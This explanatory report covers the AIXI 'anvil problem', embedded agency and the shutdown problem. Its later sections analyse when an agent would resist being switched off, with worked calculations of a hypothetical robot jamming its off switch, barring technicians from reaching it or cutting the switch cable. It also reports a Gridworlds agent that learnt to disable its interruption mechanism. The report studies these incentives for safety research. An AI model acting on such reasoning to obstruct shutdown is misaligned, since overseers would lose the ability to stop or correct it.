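# The AIXI anvil problem: self-preservation, shutdown and goal stability in an agent that cannot model its own end

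## AIXI and the assumption that the agent stands outside its world

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, introduced it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent starts knowing nothing about the world it acts on. It treats every computable world as possible, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward on average across all of them. No computer can run AIXI, but it is used as a standard of comparison. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call it the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence in *From AGI to ASI*.

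The anvil problem is an objection to using AIXI as a model for real machines. AIXI's mathematics places the agent's decision-making outside the world, so the agent could not foresee its own destruction and might drop an anvil on its own head. A 2012 forum post drew two conclusions about safety. Such an agent would not resist being switched off, and for the same reason it would not protect its goals from change. Both conclusions depend on how AIXI's formula treats the actions the agent has yet to take.

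### Actions, percepts and value

At each step, AIXI emits an action and its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of chess, where the agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. The history, written *h*, is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. In the formalism, the agent is its policy. It has no body, and its only memory is the history.

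A utility function is the rule by which an agent scores histories. For AIXI the score is the reward received, and rewards that come sooner count for more. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. The value of taking action *a* after history *h*, and following policy π from then on, in an environment ν, is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(ha)=\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha)\,\bigl[\,r+\gamma\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(hae)\,\bigr]$$

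The sum runs over every percept *e* that might come next, and the environment ν gives each one a probability. The bracket adds the percept's reward *r* to the discounted value of everything that follows, with π choosing the next action. The formula is recursive, so the value at each step contains the value at the next, without end.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) allows any discount weights with a finite sum. It divides the discounted sum of rewards by the sum of the remaining weights, which keeps values between 0 and 1 when rewards lie in that range. The formula above omits this normalising factor, which doesn't affect the agent's choices because it scales all options equally at any given step.

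In an example invented for this report, a workshop robot earns a reward of 0.8 for every step on which it works, and its discount factor is 0.9. Working forever is then worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.8 + … = 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. The recursive formula gives the same value, with 0.8 from the current step and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 from all later steps, so nine tenths of the total comes from later steps. These figures again leave out the normalising factor, which would make the total 0.8 instead of 8.

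Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives one reason for a discount of this shape. If an agent survives each cycle with probability γ, it makes sense to shrink future rewards by that factor per cycle. On this reading, the workshop robot has a one-in-ten chance of ending at each step. Nothing the robot does can change that chance, so the discount gives it no reason to be careful.

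### The mixture over environments

So far the formula assumes that the agent knows its environment. AIXI does not, and works instead with a hypothesis class, the set of environments that it considers possible. The class contains every computable environment. AIXI gives each one a starting weight of 2 to the minus K(ν), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest description of ν. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits gets about a millionth. The weighted sum is the mixture ξ:

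$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

Here *e* with the subscript 1:t stands for all percepts up to step *t*, and *a* with the same subscript for all actions. The weights are updated by Bayes' rule as percepts arrive. If an environment assigned the percepts so far a probability of one half, and the mixture assigned them one quarter, that environment's weight has doubled. If an environment assigned probability zero to a percept that then occurred, its weight is zero from then on.

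AIXI takes the action with the highest value under this mixture, on the assumption that it will also choose in the best way later:

$$a=\arg\max_{a}V^{*}_{\xi}(ha),\qquad V^{*}_{\xi}(ha)=\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid ha)\Bigl[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}V^{*}_{\xi}(hae\,a')\Bigr]$$

Hutter also writes the whole agent in one line, for a fixed lifetime of *m* steps and without a discount. At step *k* the agent takes the action

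$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[\,r_k+\dots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The line is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and *q* is a program that plays the part of an environment. The last sum covers all programs that would print exactly the given percepts if fed the given actions, and it weights each program by 2 to the minus its length. AIXI learns only by dropping programs that disagree with the percepts it has already received. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end. To the left of it, sums and maxima alternate. The calculation works backwards from the last step of the agent's life. It takes the best final action, averages over the percepts that might have led there, takes the best action before that, and so on to the present. The arg max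 on the far left returns the first action of the resulting plan. Weighting programs by length and weighting environments by K give the same mixture up to a constant factor (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*).

No other policy earns a higher expected reward under these weights, but that expectation is an average, and AIXI can still do disastrously in particular worlds. Hutter gives the example of two environments in which the first action decides all later rewards. In one, action 1 leads to reward 1 for ever and action 0 to reward 0 for ever, and in the other it is the reverse. No agent can do well in both, because it has to choose before it has learnt anything. The weights also vary, because K depends on the language in which the descriptions are written. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents,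 includes a theorem that a suitably chosen universal mixture makes almost any computable policy the uniquely best one, as long as the policy's expected value stays above some small threshold. AIXI is therefore a family of agents, one for each choice of reference language, and claims about what "AIXI would do" in a given situation deserve some caution.

AIXI's hypothesis class consists of semimeasures, probability assignments whose total may fall short of 1, and this shortfall matters for the debate over AIXI and death. A semimeasure gives each finite string of symbols *x* a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers for all one-symbol extensions of *x* add up to no more than the number for *x*. A proper probability measure would require equality. Suppose that after some history only two percepts are possible, and that an environment gives them probabilities 0.7 and 0.2. The missing 0.1 is the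 measure loss at that step, which *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets as the agent's probability of death. Such gaps arise because some programs print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. Because of the halting problem, no general procedure can identify these programs in advance, so the class has to admit them, and the mixture ξ inherits their gaps. Rescaling the probabilities to 0.7/0.9 and 0.2/0.9 would close the gap in this example, but standard AIXI does not rescale. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the full class as the lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. "Chronological" means that no percept depends on later actions. "Lower semicomputable" means that some program can approach each probability from below with estimates that never decrease, though the program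 may never show how close they are.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

A computer can simulate each environment in the class, or at least approximate it in this way from below, but it cannot do either for AIXI itself. One obstacle is that the weights depend on K, which no program can calculate for every input. Leike and Hutter prove a stronger result, and their argument also explains why AIXI cannot appear among its own hypotheses.

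No program can compute AIXI's policy. If one could, a second program could use it as a subroutine and act as an environment that gives reward 0 for as long as the agent follows the policy, and 1 at every step after its first departure. This adversarial environment would be computable, so it would belong to AIXI's hypothesis class and have some positive starting weight *w*. When AIXI acts in this environment, it follows its policy, always receives 0 and learns to expect 0, so its estimate of its future value sinks towards zero and eventually drops below *w*. The environment's weight does not fall, because it has predicted every percept correctly. If it is the true environment, departing from the policy would earn 1 at every later step, so departing is worth at least *w* (on the normalised scale). That is more than AIXI expects from following its policy, which contradicts the policy's optimality.

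How uncomputable AIXI is depends on the version. In 2012 Hutter described its actions as limit-computable, meaning that a program could make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. Leike and Hutter qualified this claim, because it is harder to establish that two actions are exactly tied than to find the better of two unequal ones, and because the original definition for an infinite lifetime adds a further difficulty. AIXI is still limit-computable if the agent is allowed to fall short of the best value by a small margin and uses the recursive value formula given above.

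Computable approximations give up more than that. AIXItl, which Hutter proposed along with AIXI, considers only programs up to length *l* and allows each at most time *t* per step. These programs are candidate policies, and each outputs an action and an estimate of its own expected value. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the policies that provably never overestimate their value. At every step, it runs all of these and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives a set-up time that grows exponentially with the length of the proofs, and a time per step on the order of *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup>. Even for policies of only up to 100 bits, that means about 10<sup>30</sup> runs per step. Hutter concedes that AIXItl is still intractable. MC-AIXI-CTW, the approximation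 that people have actually run, replaces the class of all programs with a mixture of simple statistical models and the full search with random sampling. It learnt noughts and crosses, a small version of poker and a version of Pacman without being given the rules.

### Where the formula puts the agent

In the value formula, everything after the first step depends on the term with the maximum over *a′*. This term represents the agent's later choices. It assumes that at every later history, whatever has happened in the meantime, the action will be the one that maximises reward as the agent now calculates it. The 7.2 for the workshop robot comes from this assumption. The calculation includes a long future of work because working maximises reward, but it doesn't account for whether the machinery that does the maximising will still exist.

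No hypothesis in the class can correct this, because an environment is a function from actions to probabilities of percepts. In the notation, actions stand to the right of the double bar as inputs, and the environment assigns them no probability. It may respond to an action in any computable way, or ignore it, but it does not describe how actions come about, so it cannot imply that the next one will be anything other than the best. Wyeth and Hutter therefore describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. Hutter's 2003 diagram likewise shows agent and environment as two computers joined by a pair of tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each computer also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach.

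An agent that stands outside its world is usually compared to someone playing a video game. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their world, describes a player called Alexei, who sees the game only on a screen and affects it only through a controller. Alexei has to work out which game he is playing, but he does not have to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can touch it. Agents in this position are called dualistic. The dualistic assumption does no harm for a chess program, because no move on the board affects the processor. It is false when the agent's actions, or other events it could influence, can affect the hardware it runs on.

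AIXI is also missing from its own picture of the world because it is incomputable. Genewein and colleagues point out that all of AIXI's hypotheses are computable, so none can contain it. AIXItl removes this obstacle but keeps the dualistic assumption. It is a finite program that can run on a machine inside a computable world, and some hypothesis could in principle describe that world, including the machine. But its proofs check each candidate policy's estimate against that policy's value under the mixture ξ, and this value is defined on the assumption that the policy will go on choosing the actions, whatever happens in the world. This matters for the anvil problem because nobody will ever build AIXI, and the objection would be of little interest if it vanished in every version that a machine could run.

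### Agents inside their world

An embedded agent's computation is a physical part of its environment, and the environment can change that computation. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the environment as a computation that simulates the agent, among other things. *Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei with Emmy, who plays real life. Emmy has no clean channels for input and output. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

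The last feature changes the meaning of "future actions". For Alexei they are free inputs that he will supply when the time comes, while for Emmy they are events in the world, with causes that she may be able to predict and others may be able to alter. If a technician edits the workshop robot's program tonight, the robot's actions tomorrow will follow from the edited program. An embedded agent with a good enough model of itself could take that into account today. But once its own action is another fact to predict, it is no longer clear what it means to ask what would happen if it acted otherwise, a difficulty that Alexei does not face.

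### Omohundro's argument and what it presupposes

Much of the concern about switching off advanced AI systems goes back to Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Martin and colleagues cite it for the idea of a self-preservation drive, a tendency to avoid one's own destruction because survival serves one's goals. Omohundro argues that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running, even if nobody wrote survival into the goal and the system has no survival instinct or fear of death. For example, a system that pursues winning at chess will win no more games if it stops running.

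A similar argument supports goal preservation, the tendency to keep one's utility function from being changed. If someone altered the chess system so that it valued losing, it would later lose on purpose. That outcome is bad according to its present goal, so the system has a reason to prevent the change. *Embedded Agency* likewise notes that an agent may have an instrumental incentive not to let others modify it. These arguments apply to most goals, but not all. A system that aims at its own shutdown gains nothing by surviving, and one that already cares about staying correctable may accept a change of goals.

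The argument depends on what the agent can predict. To have a reason to survive, it must represent a future in which its computation has stopped, and see that an event it can influence would cause or prevent that future. The workshop robot loses a future worth 8 if someone switches it off and it earns nothing afterwards. A robot that foresees this loss will give up anything worth less than 8 to avoid it, but one that expects the 8 either way will give up nothing. To have a reason to preserve its goal, the agent must also foresee that a changed rule will determine its later actions, and it must judge those actions by its current goal, since the change may look like an improvement by the new one.

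Omohundro's argument may not fully apply to AIXI, even though AIXI has a goal and plans for it better than any rival. AIXI's formula has no term for a future in which anything other than its own maximisation picks the actions. An environment that ignores the agent's actions or a semimeasure that sums to less than 1 might stand in for such a future. Much of the dispute over the anvil problem is about how well these substitutes represent it.

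## The argument that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head

The anvil comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches and writes about the risks of advanced AI. The earliest traceable version of the objection is a blog comment he posted on 15 March 2008, disagreeing with a reader who had said that AIXItl would give us a working AI if it had enough computing time. Yudkowsky predicted that both AIXI and AIXItl would eventually drop an anvil on their own heads to see what happened, because neither could model an outside event changing its own computation. He said AIXI could not understand drugs for the same reason. He had already criticised AIXI's lack of a self-model on a mailing list in 2003, but his examples there were games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do better by cooperating although each is tempted to cheat.

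The comment is short and doesn't derive its prediction. It also makes a separate complaint, that AIXI's mathematics assumes the agent can always recover what it loses. Some guarantees of good performance depend on that assumption, but the formula doesn't. The complaint is about irreversible mistakes, which an agent that fully understood its own mortality could still make.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger (2014) developed the objection as a dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. His previous post in the series had described three symptoms of a deeper fault: AIXI's forecasts continue past its own destruction, its goals concern only its own inputs, and it has no reason to improve its hardware. He traced all three to AIXI's model of the world as a machine whose only function is to send it percepts.

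### From the formula to the anvil

The argument has three steps:

1. No hypothesis in AIXI's class contains the computation that chooses AIXI's actions. Every hypothesis takes the actions as inputs.
2. So no hypothesis implies that an event in the world could alter that computation.
3. So when AIXI plans, it assumes that after the anvil falls it will go on choosing the best action, just as it would have done otherwise.

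Suppose, for example, that the workshop robot's computer sits in a steel cabinet, with one cable from the camera and another to the arm. A hypothesis that fits the robot's experience well might simulate the whole workshop, including the cabinet, and add two rules. One reads the percepts off the camera cable, and the other places AIXI's actions on the arm cable. In this hypothesis, the processor has no effect on the arm, so if an anvil crushes the processor but leaves both cables intact, the simulated arm keeps moving as AIXI directs, while the real arm stops.

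Under the same hypothesis, a robot rewarded for saving electricity would have a reason to remove its own processor, even without curiosity. The simulated processor draws power and gives off heat, and the simulated arm works just as well without it.

A more accurate hypothesis would drop the second rule and let the simulated processor drive the arm. But its predictions would then not depend on the actions that AIXI supplies, so it would add the same value to every action and could not affect the choice. Even if it had 99% of the weight, the hypotheses with the other 1% would determine what the robot does.

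### What AIXI's incomputability adds

AIXI is also excluded from its own hypothesis class because it is incomputable. Its incomputability, sometimes given as the reason AIXI cannot foresee the anvil, supports only step 1. That step would hold even if AIXI were computable, because its actions would still be inputs.

Incomputability alone would not be much of an obstacle to predicting what a falling anvil would do. It rules out a complete and exact model of AIXI, but a rough model of the hardware is enough to predict that a crushed processor computes nothing. People cannot simulate their own brains, yet they know what an anvil would do to them. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia argues similarly that mathematicians reason about incomputable objects all the time, and that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one. AIXI's problem is that it has no way to connect the prediction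 about its processor with its own future choices.

Bensinger similarly argues that AIXItl is too large to appear in its own hypothesis space. Strictly, the limits on length and time apply to its candidate policies, not to the mixture of worlds against which it checks their estimates. AIXItl is therefore too large for any candidate to simulate in full in the time allowed, but a candidate could still use a cruder model of it. Looser limits would not help with steps 2 and 3, which depend on treating actions as inputs.

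### Whether AIXI can represent its own destruction

Discussions of the anvil often conflate four claims: that AIXI cannot represent its destruction, that it expects to survive, that it is indifferent to survival, and that it will destroy itself. These claims need different premises, and the three steps establish only some of them.

Take the claim that AIXI cannot represent its destruction. A commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that AIXI's class includes programs with a switch in them. Up to some event, AIXI's actions drive the arm, and after it the program ignores them. In one such program, the event is the anvil's landing. From then on the camera cable carries nothing, the reward is 0 at every step, and no action makes any difference. A robot that plans with this hypothesis has as much reason to avoid the anvil as one that understands death. (Some researchers also read measure loss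 as a representation of death.)

In reply to a related comment, Bensinger said that AIXI can entertain every physical hypothesis but not every indexical one. An indexical hypothesis is about which thing in the world one is, like a "you are here" mark added to a complete map of a building. The analogy is inexact, because a hypothesis like the simulated workshop does locate AIXI's senses and limbs by specifying where its percepts come from and where its actions go. But it cannot specify where in the world those actions are chosen.

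Steps 1 and 2 support only the narrow claim that no hypothesis describes AIXI ceasing to choose actions. The programs with a switch are counterexamples to the broader claim that AIXI cannot represent a future as bad for it as death.

### Whether it expects to survive

Step 3 is an assumption only about how well AIXI will choose, and no evidence can change it. It doesn't imply that AIXI will survive, and it leaves open what the world will do. A chess player who has lost her queen can assume that she will play every remaining move as well as possible and still expect to lose. AIXI can likewise assume that it will always choose well and still predict a future in which no choice brings any reward.

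What AIXI predicts will happen after the anvil falls depends on how it weights its hypotheses. When Xia asks what AIXI would expect to experience at that moment, Bensinger replies that it is hard to say. If all its experience comes from a laboratory, it will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect a clearer view once the camera is gone. It might even expect to fly, without a heavy body holding it down.

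Bensinger argues that AIXI will never give much weight to the hypothesis that its percepts will go permanently blank. Suppose that a 1,000-bit program has predicted every percept so far and would go on producing percepts of the same kind. A version that goes permanently blank after the anvil falls needs an extra rule. If that rule takes 10 bits, the longer program starts with 1/1,024 of the shorter one's weight, and the ratio stays the same because both have predicted the past equally well. Bensinger applies the same reasoning to programs that halt, and to a proposal for adding a special symbol for death to the percepts. Xia objects that some sequences do end in permanent zeros. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor might well expect 2 and then only zeros. Bensinger replies that a robot's experience is instead a long and complicated record in which zeros have always been followed by something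 else.

The weak point of this argument is the assumption that a blank needs an extra rule. Another commenter thought it more likely that a program would need an extra rule to keep the pictures coming. If a program simulates the workshop and reads percepts off the camera cable, it will go blank without any extra rule when the cable is cut, because a severed cable carries no signal. A third commenter answered that any hypothesis AIXI uses must already treat the part of the world that percepts and actions pass through as special.

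Both comments seem right, but about different parts of the robot. If the anvil cuts the camera cable, the simulated workshop produces a blank on its own, so AIXI could correctly predict the loss of its sight. But AIXI could get the loss of its processor completely wrong, because the special rule for the arm cable keeps the simulated robot working when the anvil crushes only the processor.

Versions of AIXI with a fixed lifetime have the same problem. Xia suggests that if the agent ignores all rewards after step *m*, then reaching step *m* is equivalent to dying. But as Bensinger points out, the programmer sets *m* in advance, and AIXI cannot represent the possibility that an accident might make *m* come earlier.

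### Watching an identical machine

AIXI would not learn about its own mortality from seeing an anvil destroy a second robot of the same design as its own, because it doesn't place itself in a class with other minds. A person in its position would conclude that an anvil could kill them too. Bensinger explains that he thinks of himself as one mind among many, so when he sees others die or suffer brain damage, he learns something about a class of beings that includes him.

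The first robot keeps receiving percepts when the second robot is destroyed. As one commenter noted, the destruction is simply another input. The first robot may work out exactly why the second one stopped, but the simulated workshop represents the two machines differently. The second robot's processor drives its arm, so the arm stops when the processor breaks. AIXI's own actions enter the simulation at the first robot's arm cable, where the state of that robot's processor does not affect them. One hypothesis can include both facts, so AIXI can know everything about the wreck beside it and still expect its own arm to keep working.

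That shows only that the example need not teach AIXI anything about itself, and another comment on the post describes how it might. In the comment's scenario, several AIXItl machines share a room, and each can read the others' records of percepts and rewards through a socket. An anvil falls on one machine, and the others then read garbage from it. Each machine now has to explain both its own records and its neighbours', and the shortest program that produces both may use the same routine for each. That program would predict that an anvil falling on the observing machine would turn its records to garbage too. The assumption in step 3 would still be false, but the forecast reward would drop, and the machine would keep away from anvils. The commenter thought this plausible but did not prove that the program with the shared routine would be the shortest.

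### Whether it is indifferent to survival

AIXI's formula has no term for the survival of its hardware, but that alone doesn't make AIXI indifferent to whether the hardware survives. Omohundro's chess system has no such term either and still has a reason to protect itself. AIXI would protect its hardware for the same kind of reason if its forecast of reward depended on that hardware.

The agent may protect some of its parts and not others. If the workshop robot expects no reward after losing its camera cable, but expects to keep working normally after losing its processor, it will protect only the cable.

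The robot might also notice that the signals leaving the cabinet always match the actions it has just chosen. One commenter thought this would be enough to make AIXI cautious, since breaking the cabinet might cut it off from the world. Bensinger agreed that AIXI could learn a lot about such a computer, but expected it to treat the computer as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. People are more careless with their tools than with their own heads, but they rarely smash a tool they rely on. The charge of indifference is therefore fair only for parts of the machine whose loss would not change AIXI's forecast.

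### Whether it will destroy itself

Even an agent that is certain of surviving needs a reason to drop an anvil on its own head. Commenters on Bensinger's post observed that many people expect to live on after death, yet don't drop anvils on their heads. AIXI will drop the anvil only if it expects more reward from doing so than from any other action.

The workshop robot earns 0.8 per step with a discount factor of 0.9, so working forever is worth 8. Suppose it expects a reward of 1 for dropping the anvil on itself and normal work from the next step onwards. Dropping the anvil is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, which is 0.2 more than working, so the robot drops it. If the anvil destroys the processor, the robot earns at most 1 in total, at least 7 less than if it had kept working.

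The result is sensitive to the forecast. The table keeps the reward of 1 for the attempt and varies what the robot expects afterwards.

| Forecast after the anvil | Value of trying | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work at 0.8 per step | 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 | Drop the anvil |
| No clear idea, averaging 0.5 per step | 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 | Keep working |
| Reward 0 at every step | 1 + 0 = 1 | Keep working |

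All of these forecasts are compatible with the three steps of the argument. A small doubt can be enough to stop the robot from trying the anvil. If it gives probability *p* to the forecast of zeros and the rest to normal work, trying the anvil is worth 1 + 7.2 × (1 − *p*), which falls below 8 once *p* is more than 1/36, or about 3%. But a robot that is doing badly has less to lose. If it earned only 0.2 per step, working would be worth 2, and it would drop the anvil even with no clear idea of what would follow.

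Yudkowsky considered a slightly different case, in which the agent drops the anvil as an experiment. AIXI has no separate drive to explore, but it will run a test when it could gain more reward from the answer than it would lose by testing. Suppose that one hypothesis, with probability *q*, predicts a reward of 1 now and at every later step if the robot drops the anvil. If the hypothesis is right, the robot gains 10. If it is wrong, the robot expects to lose one step's reward and go back to work, which leaves 7.2. The test is worth running if 10*q* + 7.2 × (1 − *q*) is more than 8, which requires *q* to be above 2/7, or about 29%. For a more patient robot, with a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold drops to about 4%, because one lost step matters less when future rewards count for more. A robot that foresaw the end of its own computation would expect the test to end all its future rewards,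 and would not run it.

Yudkowsky's prediction comes true only if AIXI at some point gives a hypothesis that favours dropping the anvil enough weight to justify the attempt, and has not learnt by then to expect a loss. The formula guarantees neither condition. A commenter on Bensinger's post objected that AIXI doesn't necessarily drop the anvil, and only fails to believe that its inputs can ever stop. An agent that fails to learn to protect itself is exposed to accidents, but it may never have a reason to cause one. AIXI's behaviour also depends heavily on the reference language, so some versions would drop the anvil at the first opportunity and others would never drop it.

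In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter still described AIXI's failures as an embedded agent as "commonly asserted", and set out to state them formally and prove that they occur. They worked mainly with a variant called Joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, they show, among other failures, that this variant cannot learn certain sequences chosen by an adversary. These results do not carry over directly to the anvil argument, because that argument depends on AIXI treating its actions as pure inputs, which Joint AIXI does not do.

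Bensinger acknowledged in a reply to a commenter that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death and eventually arrived at one.

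## The claim that an agent blind to its own end is easy to switch off

Yudkowsky and Bensinger treat AIXI's blindness to its own end as a defect, but *AI "Boxing" and Utility Functions* (2012) suggests that it makes AIXI safer in one respect. The post, by nigerweiss on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, is about how to do research on software that might improve itself until nobody could control it. According to nigerweiss, AIXI cannot conceive of its own nonexistence, so it has no preferences about its own mortality and will not resist a shutdown. If it started to get out of control, its operators could "pull the plug on it without fuss".

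The post is only a few paragraphs long, and nigerweiss presented it as a rough idea, asking readers to point out problems. Most of it is about a drawback, that such an agent's goals are open to change, and a proposed remedy, a modified utility function. The case for easy shutdown takes two sentences and rests on two assumptions that nigerweiss doesn't defend. The first is that an agent with no concept of its own nonexistence will expect nothing bad from a shutdown, though a forecast of permanent zero reward would deter AIXI just as well. The second is that survival is the only reason an agent could have to obstruct a shutdown.

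### Not foreseeing shutdown and not minding it

An agent might leave its off switch alone because it doesn't foresee a shutdown, or because it foresees one and doesn't mind. The argument about AIXI relies on the first reason. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, explores the second. He imagines a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it is turning against humanity. A very capable AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong then imagines an indifferent AI, which could know all about the detonator and still have nothing to gain by interfering.

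A blind agent leaves the switch alone only while it wrongly predicts what the switch will do, so a better model of its own hardware could make it start to resist. This differs from an agent that is indifferent to being switched off, which stays indifferent even when someone explains the switch to it.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as an example of an AI that people can shut down whenever they want. MuZero doesn't know that anyone could shut it down and has no means of preventing it. The lack of means is enough by itself, because a program that can only make moves in a game cannot reach its own power supply. Thornley contrasts MuZero with an imagined agent that knows about shutdown and may be able to disable its off switch. An AIXI controlling a robot would fall between the two. It could reach the switch but might not foresee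 what the switch does, so its operators would be relying on its ignorance alone.

Blind and indifferent agents may behave the same way until someone presses the off button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied a version of Armstrong's proposal in *Corrigibility* and proved that, before the button is pressed, their indifferent agent acts exactly like one that believes nobody will press it. Afterwards, the indifferent agent shuts itself down because its utility function then favours doing so. A blind agent has no such motive and stops only because its processor loses power.

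This matters when a safe shutdown needs the agent's help, because blindness to its own end makes an agent easier to unplug but no more likely to obey a request to stop. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) separates the agent's decision to obey a request from the shutdown itself, partly so that the model can include a person who pulls the plug whatever the agent decides. Suppose the workshop robot is holding a heavy casting above a bench. Cutting the power might drop the casting, so the operator asks the robot to lower it and stop. The robot would lose all its future reward by stopping for good, and it has no reason to agree.

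### What blocking the switch is worth

Suppose a switch on the workshop robot's cabinet cuts power only to the processor, and the robot can jam it permanently by giving up one step of work. Jamming the switch earns nothing in that step and leaves 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 from later work. A blind robot expects to keep working whether or not anyone presses the switch, so it values not jamming at the full 8. It therefore leaves the switch alone, however likely a press is.

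Now suppose the robot foresees a probability *q* that someone will press the switch after this step, and that a press would end its earnings. Carrying on is worth 0.8 + 7.2 × (1 − *q*), or 8 − 7.2*q*. This is less than 7.2 when *q* exceeds 1/9, so the robot jams the switch if it thinks a press is more than about 11% likely.

That threshold is for a single possible press. If the same risk recurs after every step, about 1.2% per step is enough for the robot to jam the switch. A more patient robot would interfere at a lower risk. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would jam the switch to avoid a single press that was only about 1% likely. Thornley proves more generally that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence a later press.

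The two robots differ only in their forecasts, and many forecasts are possible between theirs. Suppose a robot is certain that someone will press the switch, but gives probability *p* to earning nothing afterwards and the remaining probability to working as normal. The calculation is the same as before with *p* in place of *q*, so the robot jams the switch if *p* is above 1/9. The operators can therefore rely on its blindness only if it is at least about 89% sure that the press won't affect its reward.

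### When a blind agent expects shutdown to cost it reward

Unplugging the robot would cut power to the camera and arm as well as the processor. AIXI can foresee losing the camera and arm, as it can when a cable is cut. If it expects no reward without them, it has a reason to guard the plug, and the 11% threshold applies here too. Unplugging the robot is therefore one of the less promising ways to stop an AIXI. A switch that stopped only the processor would be harder for it to recognise as a threat.

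A blind robot could also learn to resist shutdown from the events that come before it. Suppose that technicians clear the workbench before they switch the robot off for maintenance, so that it earns nothing for its last ten steps. After several rounds of maintenance, the robot learns from its records that a visit from the technicians is followed by ten steps without reward and then normal work. If it expects a visit after the current step with probability *q*, carrying on is worth about 8 − 4.7*q*. If it could keep the technicians out for good by spending one step barring the door, it would do so once *q* was above about 17%. It would do this to protect ten steps of reward, but the technicians could then not reach the switch.

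In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a similar problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it learns to favour staying indoors, avoiding shutdowns only because they coincide with lost reward.

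In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues describe a learning program that goes further and disables the interruption itself. The agent moves around a grid, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 when it reaches a goal. Its direct route crosses a square where, half the time, the environment holds it in place until the episode ends. A button off that route disables this mechanism. The researchers trained two algorithms for a million steps each, and one of them, A2C, learnt to take the longer route and press the button. A2C builds no model of its world, let alone its own hardware, so it cannot have been trying to survive. It had repeatedly lost points on the interruption square, and pressing the button led to higher scores.

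The other algorithm, Rainbow, ignored the interruptions. It values each square assuming it will act in the best way from then on, as AIXI's formula does. But the result also depended on Rainbow's records showing the move that the mechanism forced, not the one the agent had proposed, whenever the mechanism overrode the agent. The researchers had to make a small change to their program to ensure this. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, likewise found that some common learning algorithms completely ignore interference with their actions, while others learn to avoid interference that lowers their reward.

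Orseau and Armstrong use this to design agents that neither avoid nor seek interruptions. They want an agent to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, which the blind robot does by default. Their interruptions temporarily replace the agent's policy, so the forced actions appear in its history as its own choices. They prove that this can work even for an ideal, uncomputable agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment. A very capable learner therefore need not resist interruption, but the proof depends on interruptions taking this form. AIXI's history normally contains the actions it chose. If an operator overrode the robot's arm but left those actions in the history, AIXI would probably learn that its commands sometimes fail, and might try to prevent such failures.

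All these examples involve temporary interruptions, or training that resumes afterwards, so the agent can learn from the results. It cannot learn from a single permanent shutdown. An operator who has never switched the robot off, and gives no warning, is therefore more likely to find it unprepared than one who has practised shutting it down.

### Obstruction without self-preservation

A blind agent may also disable its off switch for reasons unrelated to shutdown. Suppose the switch's cable runs across the workshop floor and slows the robot down. Cutting it would take one step and raise the robot's reward from 0.8 to 0.9 per step from then on. Working at the higher rate for ever is worth 9, which the one-step delay discounts to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Leaving the cable alone is worth 8, so the robot cuts it and the switch stops working.

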